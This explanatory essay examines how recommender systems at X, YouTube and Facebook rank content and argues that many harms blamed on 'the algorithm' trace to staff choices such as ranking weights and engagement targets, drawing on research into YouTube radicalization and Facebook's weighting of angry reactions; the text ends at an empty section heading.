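# Blaming "the algorithm" for harms that people and companies chose

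## What "the algorithm" is and who controls each part

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees. Amazon launched the first widely known large one in the late 1990s to suggest products, Netflix began using one for films in 2000, and social media companies adopted them in the 2010s. Recommender systems now fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and a post's place in those feeds largely determines how many people see it.

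Outside the industry, "the algorithm" is the common name for a combination of trained models, a scoring formula, hand-written rules, and the decisions of the staff who build, adjust and test them. When hatred or false stories spread on a platform, reporters and officials often blame "the algorithm", as if the software had acted alone. Some writers on AI risk go further and cite such harms as evidence that machines will, by themselves, pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people meant by it. Whether either claim holds in a given case depends on which part caused the harm and who controlled that part.

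Outsiders know more about social media recommendation systems than the term "black box" implies. For *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan (2023) drew on research papers, company statements and the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked. He found that the large platforms' systems are far more alike than different. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and, as X, added to it in 2025 and 2026, so outsiders can describe its system more closely than any other platform's.

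### How a platform builds a feed

When a user opens the app, no platform can score every post in the second or so that the user will wait, so software first draws up a shortlist. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (Twitter, 2023) describes choosing about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. Trained models did much of the selecting. One estimated how likely any two users were to interact, and another grouped users into 145,000 overlapping communities. But staff decide which sources feed the shortlist. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 back from the finished timeline and counted about 35 sources of posts from strangers. Settings outside that code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies.

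For every post on the shortlist, a model then predicts whether this user will like it, reply, repost it or keep watching. The industry calls these measurable actions engagement. In Narayanan's simplified account, the predictions are based on how similar users responded to similar posts. This requires a large record of past behavior. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates data on more than half a million videos. Twitter's 2023 model had about 48 million parameters (numbers that training adjusts) and used thousands of facts about each case to produce ten probabilities. The model that X (2026) describes in the notes to its published code produces fifteen, including the probabilities that the user will mute or block the author or report the post.

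Training produces these probabilities; no engineer writes down that a given person likes videos of trains. Staff choose which actions to predict and which data to train on, and the data matter more than the program. Narayanan notes in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that two different programs trained on the same data will behave more alike than one program trained on two different sets. The forecasts are weak for any single person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks the power of these systems, and sometimes the danger, lies in the aggregate, where they are good at identifying what will be popular with many people or with a particular niche.

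A formula turns the predictions into one number per post. In general form:

score = affinity × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one action. Each w is that action's ranking weight, which staff set to control how much the action counts. Actions such as blocking or reporting have negative weights. Affinity measures how close the user is to the poster. Facebook used it as a multiplier, while X's published formula leaves it out and adjusts separately for posts from accounts the user does not follow. The software then sorts the shortlist by score.

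Li and Gao (2026) write in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that predicting reactions is a forecasting task, while the weights in this formula are "a judgment made by the platform". In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, the model gives one post a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply, and gives another post 4%, 1% and 2%. The scores are about 0.19 and 0.30, so the second post ranks higher. In August 2026, X published a new reply weight of 5. With the other two weights unchanged, the scores become 0.145 and 0.13, and the first post ranks higher. The order flips because a person changed the reply weight, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

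Staff often change these weights. According to Narayanan, Twitter kept its weights in a separate file for that reason and had to publish them separately from the code. Staff also chose to add the predictions together, so a high chance of quick likes can make up for a low chance of replies. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system in a simulation, calibrated it on a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, and compared how much exposure went to posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sites. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow it. A simulation cannot establish what X's real users would have done, but the results are a reason to examine a formula's structure as well as its weights.

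Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which used no machine learning. Engineers wrote the affinity calculation by hand, chose a weight for each type of item (photos above text, for instance) and lowered the priority of older posts. Machine learning now predicts which content each user will find engaging, and engineers have fewer settings to adjust. Facebook kept an affinity multiplier, however, which Narayanan interprets as a deliberate limit on optimizing for engagement. A model that predicted engagement perfectly would not need the multiplier, so its presence suggests that staff wanted to favor friends and family, even if that meant fewer clicks, to improve long-term satisfaction that the model could not measure.

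Once the posts have scores, rules act on them. X's 2025 code drops anything older than 48 hours. By default, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and the score of a reply by 0.75, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56% of its original score. X can override both values in the live system. Other rules thin out repeated posts by the same author, and platforms commonly demote posts that come close to breaking their policies. Small demotions can have large effects. In a toy simulation, Narayanan found that cutting the chance that users would see a viral post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold.

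Some of these rules depend on judgments made by a trained model. X's code can remove posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labeled as spam or violent, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of those labels in the release. X published far more in August 2026, including ranking weights, but it withheld the Grok systems that predict rule violations, saying that spammers would use the information (Kumari, 2026, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

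In the notes on its current system, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and relies mainly on the model. The same notes list twelve filters, a weighted sum of the predicted actions, a penalty for repeated authors and an adjustment for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X removed the hand-made descriptions of content that engineers used to feed to the model, but it kept the judgments about what counts and how much.

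Before any of this reaches the public, staff usually run an A/B test, in which they show two versions of the product to random groups of users and compare a metric. People pick the metric and decide whether to launch. Around the start of 2021, Facebook trained models on user surveys to identify posts that people considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but its users opened the app less often, and Facebook launched a weaker one. Tests can also miss some effects. Facebook needed an unusually long experiment to learn that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Damage to an election affects both groups alike, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

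### Proxies and machine proxy pursuit

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. Platform companies want advertising revenue, returning users, and perhaps some civic good, but software can't use these goals to choose the next post for one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because every post a user sees yields feedback within seconds. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy, and it can be a poor one. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and sexualized clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. The company then switched to expected watch time, which is another proxy.

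Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a mismatch of this kind lies behind polarization and the decline in young people's mental health. She says the systems "perform as designed" but optimize signals that diverge from what users value, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. Users' responses then become the next round of training data. The paper builds a framework from earlier findings and reports no new experiment, and Lerman grants that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute. If a company has its system optimize a poor proxy, the company has made a mistake or a tradeoff, and the system need not have departed from its design.

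Machine proxy pursuit is the narrower case in which a trained system learns to raise the proxy in a way its makers neither specified nor wanted. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race. Black users, for example, saw a film advertised with a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it did not ask users for their race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, because what people watch partly reflects their race, and a model that looks only for patterns in viewing can rebuild the category, or something close to it, without anyone intending it. Engineers would recognize this mechanism as plausible, but it and the complaints do not prove that Netflix's system worked this way.

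A system might learn to change its users so that they become easier to engage. This depends on whether its training credits an action with rewards that arrive later.

The boundary is hard to draw when a model merely forecasts well. Suppose a formula gives comments a high weight and divisive posts draw the most comments. An accurate model will push divisive posts to the top, although nobody told it to favor them. One could call this machine proxy pursuit, since no one specified the content. One could also say that the staff who weighted comments heavily effectively specified the result and that users supplied the rest. The answer seems to depend on timing. Once staff know which posts their weights favor, the choice is theirs. Until then, the model has produced a result they did not foresee.

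### Where a harm can start

Harm on a platform can begin in any of four places, and the company's target metric has the broadest effect. If a company tells its teams to maximize time spent, that goal influences everything that follows, including the tests they use to decide which changes to keep.

Staff make more specific decisions, such as setting a weight, adding a filter, exempting some accounts, approving a launch or refusing to repair something. These decisions can be hard to see from outside because they can move from the rules into the model. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for its blue badge by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. Narayanan warned at the time that doubling a score does not necessarily double the audience. Bekavac and Mayer found that those multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 code. Someone had instead chosen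 to make the badge an input to the ranking model, so training now determines how much it counts, and it could even count against a post.

Users and creators supply the behavior that the models learn from, and they adapt to what gets rewarded. A former social media producer at Fox News said the team posted divisive material on purpose because it drew comments. Adversarial users deliberately exploit a platform's rules or models.

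The remaining possibility is that the trained model found something by itself, as in the Netflix case if Narayanan's explanation is right.

One harm can have several of these origins at once. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Twitter is negative because its users are or because its ranking rewards negativity, since such effects emerge from the two together. He also holds that engineers have very little control over the effects of their systems. His main example is Facebook, whose point values for reshares and comments were supposed to favor friends and family but seem to have favored outrage. This is a good objection to naming a single culprit for each harm, but a weaker one to tracing causes, because people chose these settings and can change them when unforeseen effects come to light.

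### Three questions for every case

The origins suggest what to ask when someone says that "the algorithm" did it:

- Did a person set the thing that caused the harm?
- Did people know about the harm and leave it?
- Did the system find a route that nobody specified?

Each question needs its own sort of evidence. Finding out whether a person set something often means finding the setting, which the code alone may not contain. X's 2025 release had places for 30 ranking weights, but all were set to zero because the real values were kept elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such gaps in the published code. Internal documents and testimony can show what people knew. The last question is the hardest for outsiders because it depends on what a trained model does with real users. Companies generally cannot release their models without exposing users' data, Narayanan says, and it takes experiments to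 untangle the feedback between users and model. X has published a miniature trained version that anyone can run, which helps in studying how the model works but not much in studying the feedback.

A company can choose what an algorithm optimizes without choosing each result. Narayanan thinks web ads featuring earwax or toenail fungus almost certainly come from software that optimizes the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. That share is tiny for any ad, so an ad counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the calculation leaves out the people who leave the page in disgust. A company chose clicks as the target, and advertisers learned to exploit viewers' curiosity. Nobody had to tell the software to prefer fungus, because optimizing for clicks was enough to favor it. Narayanan does not establish whether the ad companies knew about this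 and let it continue. He does say that the ads hurt both readers and the publishers that carry them, and that neither group has much power to change things.

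## YouTube's recommendations and political extremism

YouTube, Google's video site, raises the same problem on a far larger scale. The company has said recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching, and critics say these recommendations turn ordinary viewers into political extremists. They describe a "rabbit hole" in which someone starts with a mild video, YouTube suggests a stronger one, and every click brings more extreme suggestions. They are claiming both that the recommender system offers increasingly extreme videos and that watching them changes people's politics.

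### How the story was told

The best-known accusation that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in a New York Times essay in March 2018. When she tried out searches on YouTube during the 2016 election, she noticed that the recommended videos were always more extreme than what she had looked for, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018). For example, Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants and jogging videos led to ultramarathons, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). She called YouTube perhaps "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

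Tufekci blamed the company, not just its software. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more. The next year she criticized the company again in *YouTube Has a Video for That*, a column for Scientific American. She complained that people can't see how the design of recommendations keeps them at the screen, and warned of a "dangerous nexus of profit, global scale and AI".

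Tufekci's test was informal. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, a Fortune article published a day later, called it unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Some later writers dropped the caveat. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, a research paper, presents what Tufekci saw on her own screen as what "users" saw. It also cites better evidence, a preregistered study by Alfano and colleagues, which found that YouTube could promote conspiratorial videos even after fairly innocuous searches.

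In June 2019, "The Making of a YouTube Radical", by the Times technology columnist Kevin Roose, followed Caleb Cain, a college dropout who took up far-right ideas while watching YouTube and later rejected them. Longreads recommended the article with a summary that blamed both the far-right creators who made the videos that radicalized Cain and the recommendation algorithm that put many of them in front of him. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose's "biggest breakthrough" was finding a dense conference talk by a Google researcher that had fewer than a thousand views. The talk was about a new recommender that used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and could "lead the users towards a different state".

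"Rabbit Hole", the Times podcast that Roose then made about Cain and the internet, went further. On the podcast's page, the Times describes a young man in the first episode as unaware that "a force is pulling him in". In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger quotes the last episode, which described the internet as "largely being run by these sophisticated artificial intelligences". According to the narration, these show people a distorted reality, and people ask for more of it by paying attention. That account gives viewers a part but leaves out everyone who works at YouTube, although Roose had interviewed the company's chief executive for an earlier episode.

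### Watch time as a target

People at YouTube chose the recommender's goal, and their central decision was to switch it from clicks to watch time in 2012. Bloomberg interviewed more than twenty current and recent employees for a 2019 investigation, which also ran in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. It reported that executives had concluded that more viewing would let YouTube run more advertisements, and that recommendations were the best way to keep people watching. They set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, and engineers rewrote the recommender to maximize watch time. YouTube was a third of the way to the goal when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014. She embraced it, later calling it a "North Star" for technical staff, and YouTube reached it in October 2016.

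From 2015, YouTube's recommendations came from a neural network, a model that learns patterns from large amounts of data. Paul Covington, a Google engineer who co-wrote the paper describing it, presented the work at a conference in March 2017. When asked how engineers decided what the system should aim for, he said, "It's kind of a product decision." The engineers increased the metric that another division told them to increase.

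Nobody seems to have designed the network to promote outrage. But while YouTube was pursuing a billion hours of daily watch time, outrageous videos held viewers' attention, and people on the political fringes took advantage. Some YouTube engineers came to call the problem "bad virality". As with the toenail-fungus advertisements, a company chose the target and the software selected whatever served it, so it matters when staff learned of the result and what they did next.

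According to the Daily Herald, scores of people inside YouTube and Google raised concerns over several years. Before leaving Google in 2016, privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The head of YouTube policy rejected the idea. Three days after the 2016 election, an employee raised concerns at a staff meeting that publishers such as Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos, but YouTube did not immediately change its policy. In early 2018, a video claiming that victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff proposed limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, but managers refused.

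Around the same time, an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. Lawyers advised employees who did not handle moderation to avoid searching for questionable videos, because knowing about them weakened the company's legal protection. YouTube had once intervened more readily. Micah Schaffer, who joined in 2006 to write its policies, recalled that moderators reviewed videos praising anorexia, restricted some by age, removed others and kept others out of recommendations.

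A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else. She said that it had added a measure of "social responsibility" to the recommender in late 2016, that viewer satisfaction surveys had since become part of the ranking, and that extreme content generally did not perform well. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed people, some of whom left in frustration, and the "alt-right" tally can't separate videos the recommender promoted from videos people sought out. But Zunger spoke on the record, and YouTube adopted his idea in January 2019, when it created a category of "borderline" content that could stay on the site but not be recommended.

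YouTube said afterward that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50%, and by 70% for recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* that no one had independently checked these figures against people's behavior. If the figures are roughly right, a good deal of borderline viewing had come from recommendations, and staff could halve that amount by changing what the recommender was allowed to suggest.

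### What the recommender offered and what people watched

The rabbit hole claim is hard to test because someone who watches an extremist video after YouTube recommends it may have wanted such videos already, and studies of the recommendations alone can't show whether they did. *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013) followed links from extreme-right Twitter accounts to YouTube channels and then looked at what YouTube's related-video service returned. A user who opened one extreme-right video was highly likely to be recommended more. That is a filter bubble, in which the site offers more of the same, while a rabbit hole also requires the recommendations to become more extreme.

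Ribeiro and colleagues tracked the comments of nearly six million users on more than 330,000 videos to see whether people moved between milder and more extreme channels. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people who commented on "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web" channels were more likely to comment later on alt-right videos. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels from the milder ones, though Ribeiro's team found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. The comments don't show whether YouTube's recommendations led people to alt-right videos or they went there on their own.

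The most informative records of YouTube before 2019 come from ordinary browsing. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans, which the research company Nielsen logged from January 2016 to December 2019 and which included 21.4 million views of YouTube videos. The researchers sorted 974 political channels into categories from far left to far right, with a separate "anti-woke" category for channels that mainly oppose progressive social movements. Viewers showed no trend toward more extreme videos, left or right, within a sitting. Recommendations could plausibly have led to only some of the views of far-right videos, and the people who watched those videos also read far-right material elsewhere on the web.

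Far-right videos made up a small share of all viewing time on YouTube. That share rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, while the anti-woke share more than tripled to 1.02%. Because YouTube has so many users, about 335,000 Americans still watched far-right videos at least once in an average month.

These data are the strongest evidence against a mass rabbit hole before the 2019 change because they cover the years that Tufekci and Roose wrote about. But they have large gaps. The logs recorded the videos people opened but not the recommendations they saw, so a viewer might have ignored many extreme suggestions or followed one at a decisive moment. About a fifth of the video identifiers no longer returned any information, including those for every video from channels that YouTube had shut down, such as Infowars. The researchers had to estimate the politics of those videos from what people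 watched and read around them. Averages across hundreds of thousands of people could also hide a few hundred like Cain.

Chen and colleagues also recorded the recommendations. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension save the YouTube pages they visited, for a median of 133 days each. Most had answered questions about race and gender in a 2018 survey, so the researchers knew who had expressed resentment beforehand. Using lists from scholars and groups that monitor extremism, they identified 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Most of the viewing of these channels was by a small minority with high levels of resentment, who often subscribed to them or followed links from other sites. Among participants who did not subscribe to any such channel, 3% watched one of the videos after a recommendation.

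The 3% is far too low to suggest that YouTube radicalizes everyone, and "alternative" is a broad label that includes Joe Rogan, whose channel alone took more than a fifth of the time participants spent on that category. Yet a similar rate across the adult population would mean millions of people in five months. Chen and colleagues call the figure a lower bound and add that susceptible people might have been radicalized before 2019. That possibility also weakens the evidence on resentment, because a 2018 survey measured people's views before they installed the extension, but after YouTube had been recommending videos to some of them for a decade.

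### Separating the recommender from the viewer

To measure the recommender's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with bots. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, from a Nielsen panel that ran from October 2021 to December 2022. For each person, four bots watched the first 60 videos in that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then kept copying the person for another 60 videos. Of the other three, one always played the top sidebar suggestion, one picked a sidebar suggestion at random, and one picked a homepage suggestion at random.

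Each video received a partisan score according to its channel, with zero as the center and positive numbers to the right. The researchers subtracted the score of the rule-following bot from that of the copying bot and called the difference the user's preference:

preference = score of the copied viewing − score of the recommended viewing

In an invented example, a bot that copies a person's viewing averages 0.20 and a bot that plays the top suggestion averages 0.12. The recommended videos still lean right, but the person chose videos further to the right than YouTube would have recommended, so the recommender had a moderating influence. In the experiment, the estimated baseline difference was positive under every rule, at 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for the rest of the sidebar, on a scale where one standard deviation was 0.08. The differences were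 small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right videos.

This also helps explain why audits reach less reassuring conclusions. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), by Haroon and colleagues, argues that earlier tests with fake accounts probably underestimated the pathways to radicalization. Using 100,000 such accounts, they found that YouTube steered right-wing users toward ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations. This is compatible with the bots' results because the recommender can offer a right-wing viewer slanted videos that are still milder than what the viewer would pick.

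In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right user's viewing history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly when the far-right history was longer. Someone who stops watching far-right videos therefore continues to see some recommended.

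The word "preference" is a little too strong, though. The people whose histories the bots copied had been choosing among YouTube's recommendations, possibly for years, so earlier recommendations may have helped form some of the tastes that the method attributes to them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues name other limits. The bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, the histories came only from desktop computers, and a channel's score hides differences among its videos. Most importantly, nobody can recreate YouTube as it was before 2019, so they apply their findings only to the period since.

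### Whether the videos change minds

Liu and colleagues tested whether watching recommended videos changes people's opinions, which none of those studies measured. In four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants, they built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and varied the mix. Participants began with a video on gun control or the minimum wage and could choose up to four more. After each video, one group saw two suggestions on each side of the issue, while another saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before and again right afterward.

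The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowering the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal answers to 1 for the most conservative, nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The design could detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 and did detect slight persuasion from the starting video itself, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain why the recommendations had so little effect.

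The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole theory directly. The researchers assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences stayed equally extreme and others grew more so. The escalation made no detectable difference. In the real recommendations the researchers had collected, an extreme video tended to lead to slightly milder ones.

These experiments partly avoid the 2019 problem because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. If the old system recommended more one-sided videos, the researchers imitated that and still found little effect. But participants watched for 23 minutes on average, while Cain's story covers years, and the experimental site did not tailor suggestions to a person's past viewing. For ethical reasons, the team also avoided white nationalism and vaccine skepticism, two subjects on which people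 worry most about radicalization. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out strong effects on a small, susceptible group.

Chen's browser data, the bots and the experiments with altered recommendations all date from after YouTube changed its system. For the years of the billion-hour goal, outsiders have mainly the Nielsen panel, which did not record recommendations, and audits of what was on offer. Support for the claim that YouTube radicalized its users en masse in 2016 is therefore weak, and there is even less for the claim that it never radicalized anyone, which the tests were not designed to establish.

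### Supply, demand and a powerful technology

Munger thinks the argument went wrong when it focused on recommendations. He and a co-author had proposed studying political videos through supply and demand. YouTube greatly increased the production of political video, and more people than before had hours when they could watch or listen. Truck drivers, for example, can listen while driving but can't read. Cain's viewing time soared when he got a warehouse job that allowed earphones. In this account, the recommender efficiently matches supply to demand and accelerates some trends, but it does not create either the supply or the demand.

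Munger asks how different the recommender would have had to be to keep Cain, the subject of Roose's story, from being radicalized. Cain came to the far-right YouTuber Stefan Molyneux through a recommendation, watched more of his videos, and then saw him as a guest of Joe Rogan. Molyneux was popular at the time, and people found new things to watch before recommendation software existed. Cain could have worked through Molyneux's back catalog in order of popularity, or watched a channel that ran one show after another, as cable news does. Munger bets that the outcome would not have been very different.

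The supply of videos was also uneven. From about 2013 to 2017, by the best data Munger had, English-language YouTube offered plenty of far-right politics in the style of alternative internet culture and almost nothing comparable from the left. Any system that recommended videos to suit a young man with those tastes and an interest in politics would have sent him to much the same place. Cain also left the far right by watching more YouTube, once left-wing creators such as ContraPoints and Destiny were making videos in a style he liked. This is one person's history, and Munger's answer about what would have happened otherwise is a guess, but it exposes a gap in the original story, which left out what a harmless recommender would have shown Cain.

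Munger also criticizes opponents of YouTube who exaggerate the power of its technology, citing Roose's interview with Wojcicki, the company's chief executive. When Roose described humans who "sort of tinker" with the algorithm's results, Wojcicki interrupted to say that "hopefully we do more than tinker", and spoke of advanced technology and scientific work. Munger thinks she could not let even a slight belittling of her technology pass, and he asks why the company's opponents would repeat its claims. Her reply can also be read as saying that the people who adjust the system control it, since Roose had belittled their role. On that reading, she was taking credit for decisions that people overlook when they describe the algorithm as an intelligence that runs itself, which makes it harder for the company to blame "the algorithm" when things go wrong.

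### What recommendations still do for creators

Explaining extremism on YouTube by supply and demand does not absolve the company, because the company influences the supply. Munger holds the supply constant in his thought experiment about Cain, and the experiments with bots and altered recommendations likewise used only videos that already existed. But creators respond to audiences and money, so if recommendations bring viewers to angry political videos and advertising pays for those views, creators have a reason to make more of them. Recommendations could then make a platform more extreme even if every viewer got only what they were looking for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that production responds to incentives and that research on YouTube has mostly treated the supply as fixed.

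Creators' intentions also matter. The Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) describes a report in which the research institute Data & Society concluded that right-wing personalities on the site were deliberately trying to radicalize viewers. Some critics therefore blame the entire business, not just its recommendations. The Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* points readers to one such essay.

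Executives controlled much of this, as their decisions about money show. From 2016 staff worked on a plan, Project Bean, to pay creators according to how many people watched and for how long, whether or not their videos carried advertisements. One person involved told Bloomberg that the plan would probably have made the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones one of the best-paid people on YouTube. Wojcicki took it to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in October 2017, and he rejected it. Two people familiar with the exchange said this was partly because he feared it would worsen filter bubbles, while a third said it was because the plan complicated payments. A month later YouTube removed thousands of channels or stripped them of advertising.

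The 2019 change had less effect on the audiences creators had already built. YouTube's figure of 70% covered only recommendations of channels the viewer had not subscribed to, and Chen and colleagues found that people who watched alternative and extremist channels in 2020 often subscribed to them. Subscribing prompts YouTube to recommend a channel's videos, so the site kept sending these viewers to creators who profited from them. In January 2021, 213 of the 290 extremist channels on the researchers' list were still on YouTube.

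## Facebook's points for angry reactions

Outsiders know more about how Facebook ranked posts than how YouTube ranked videos, because Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager until May 2021, shared more than 1,300 internal documents with US authorities. The Wall Street Journal published stories about them that September as the Facebook Files, and other news organizations followed in October with the Facebook Papers. Gizmodo later released many of the documents, which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The documents show how many points staff gave each kind of reaction and why some of those numbers took years to change.

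### How staff set the points

In February 2016, Facebook added five reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017, each reaction counted as much as five likes in the ranking formula. Staff reasoned that a reaction showed stronger feeling than a like because it took an extra step. Facebook also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to use. Publicly, it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

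By late 2017 Facebook was worried because comments, likes and reshares had fallen all year and people were writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff never established why, but they suspected that video and other professional content was partly responsible. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family, which he said was better for people than passive viewing. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that training videos and memos also gave the decline in engagement as a motive for the change.

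Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide its point values, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN Business. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these values:

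| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. A message or reshare with a photo or video also counted as significant. Staff then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

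These numbers did not follow directly from the survey. Many people put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet a reshare with a few words added got the top score. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the document describing the work doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts. Facebook said it had tested three versions on some users before launch. The change met the business's needs by slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of people using Facebook each day.

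In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. A story about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, the employee wrote, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would probably attract angry reactions and therefore more distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible but that the company was already working to avoid promoting "engagement bait", according to a news report carried by Canal Meio. The employee was guessing, as nobody had measured the effect yet, but could make the guess from the weights without any special insight into machine learning.

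### One set of predictions, two rankings

As with Twitter's reply weight, a change in the angry weight could reverse the order of two posts while the model's predictions stayed the same. Suppose, in an invented example, the model predicts that a user has a 0.20 chance of liking Post A and will do nothing else with it. It predicts a 0.05 chance that the same user will like Post B and a 0.06 chance of an angry reaction. With an angry reaction worth five likes, the scores are:

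Post A: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

Post B: (0.05 × 1) + (0.06 × 5) = 0.35

Post B ranks higher. Facebook later lowered the angry weight in steps, and the scores would have changed as follows:

| Period | Angry weight | Post A | Post B | Higher post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | B |
| 2018 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.29 | B |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | A |
| From about October 2020 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | A |

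The order of these two posts flips once the weight drops below 2.5, which happens only with the second cut.

The example leaves out comments, which counted for more than reactions. At the 2018 weight of 30, a 1% chance of a significant comment would add 0.30 to Post B's score, the same as a 6% chance of an angry reaction added at a weight of five. If Post B also tended to start arguments, it could lose all its points for anger and still rank above Post A.

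Staff counted a click on the angry face as a reason to show a post, although people may click it to object to the post. Zuckerberg had suggested using it that way. When a user asked him for a "dislike" button, he answered, "You can use the angry face." In December 2019, a Facebook researcher observed that the company was giving the angry face four times the weight of a like when deciding whether to show people more of the same.

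### How publishers and parties adapted

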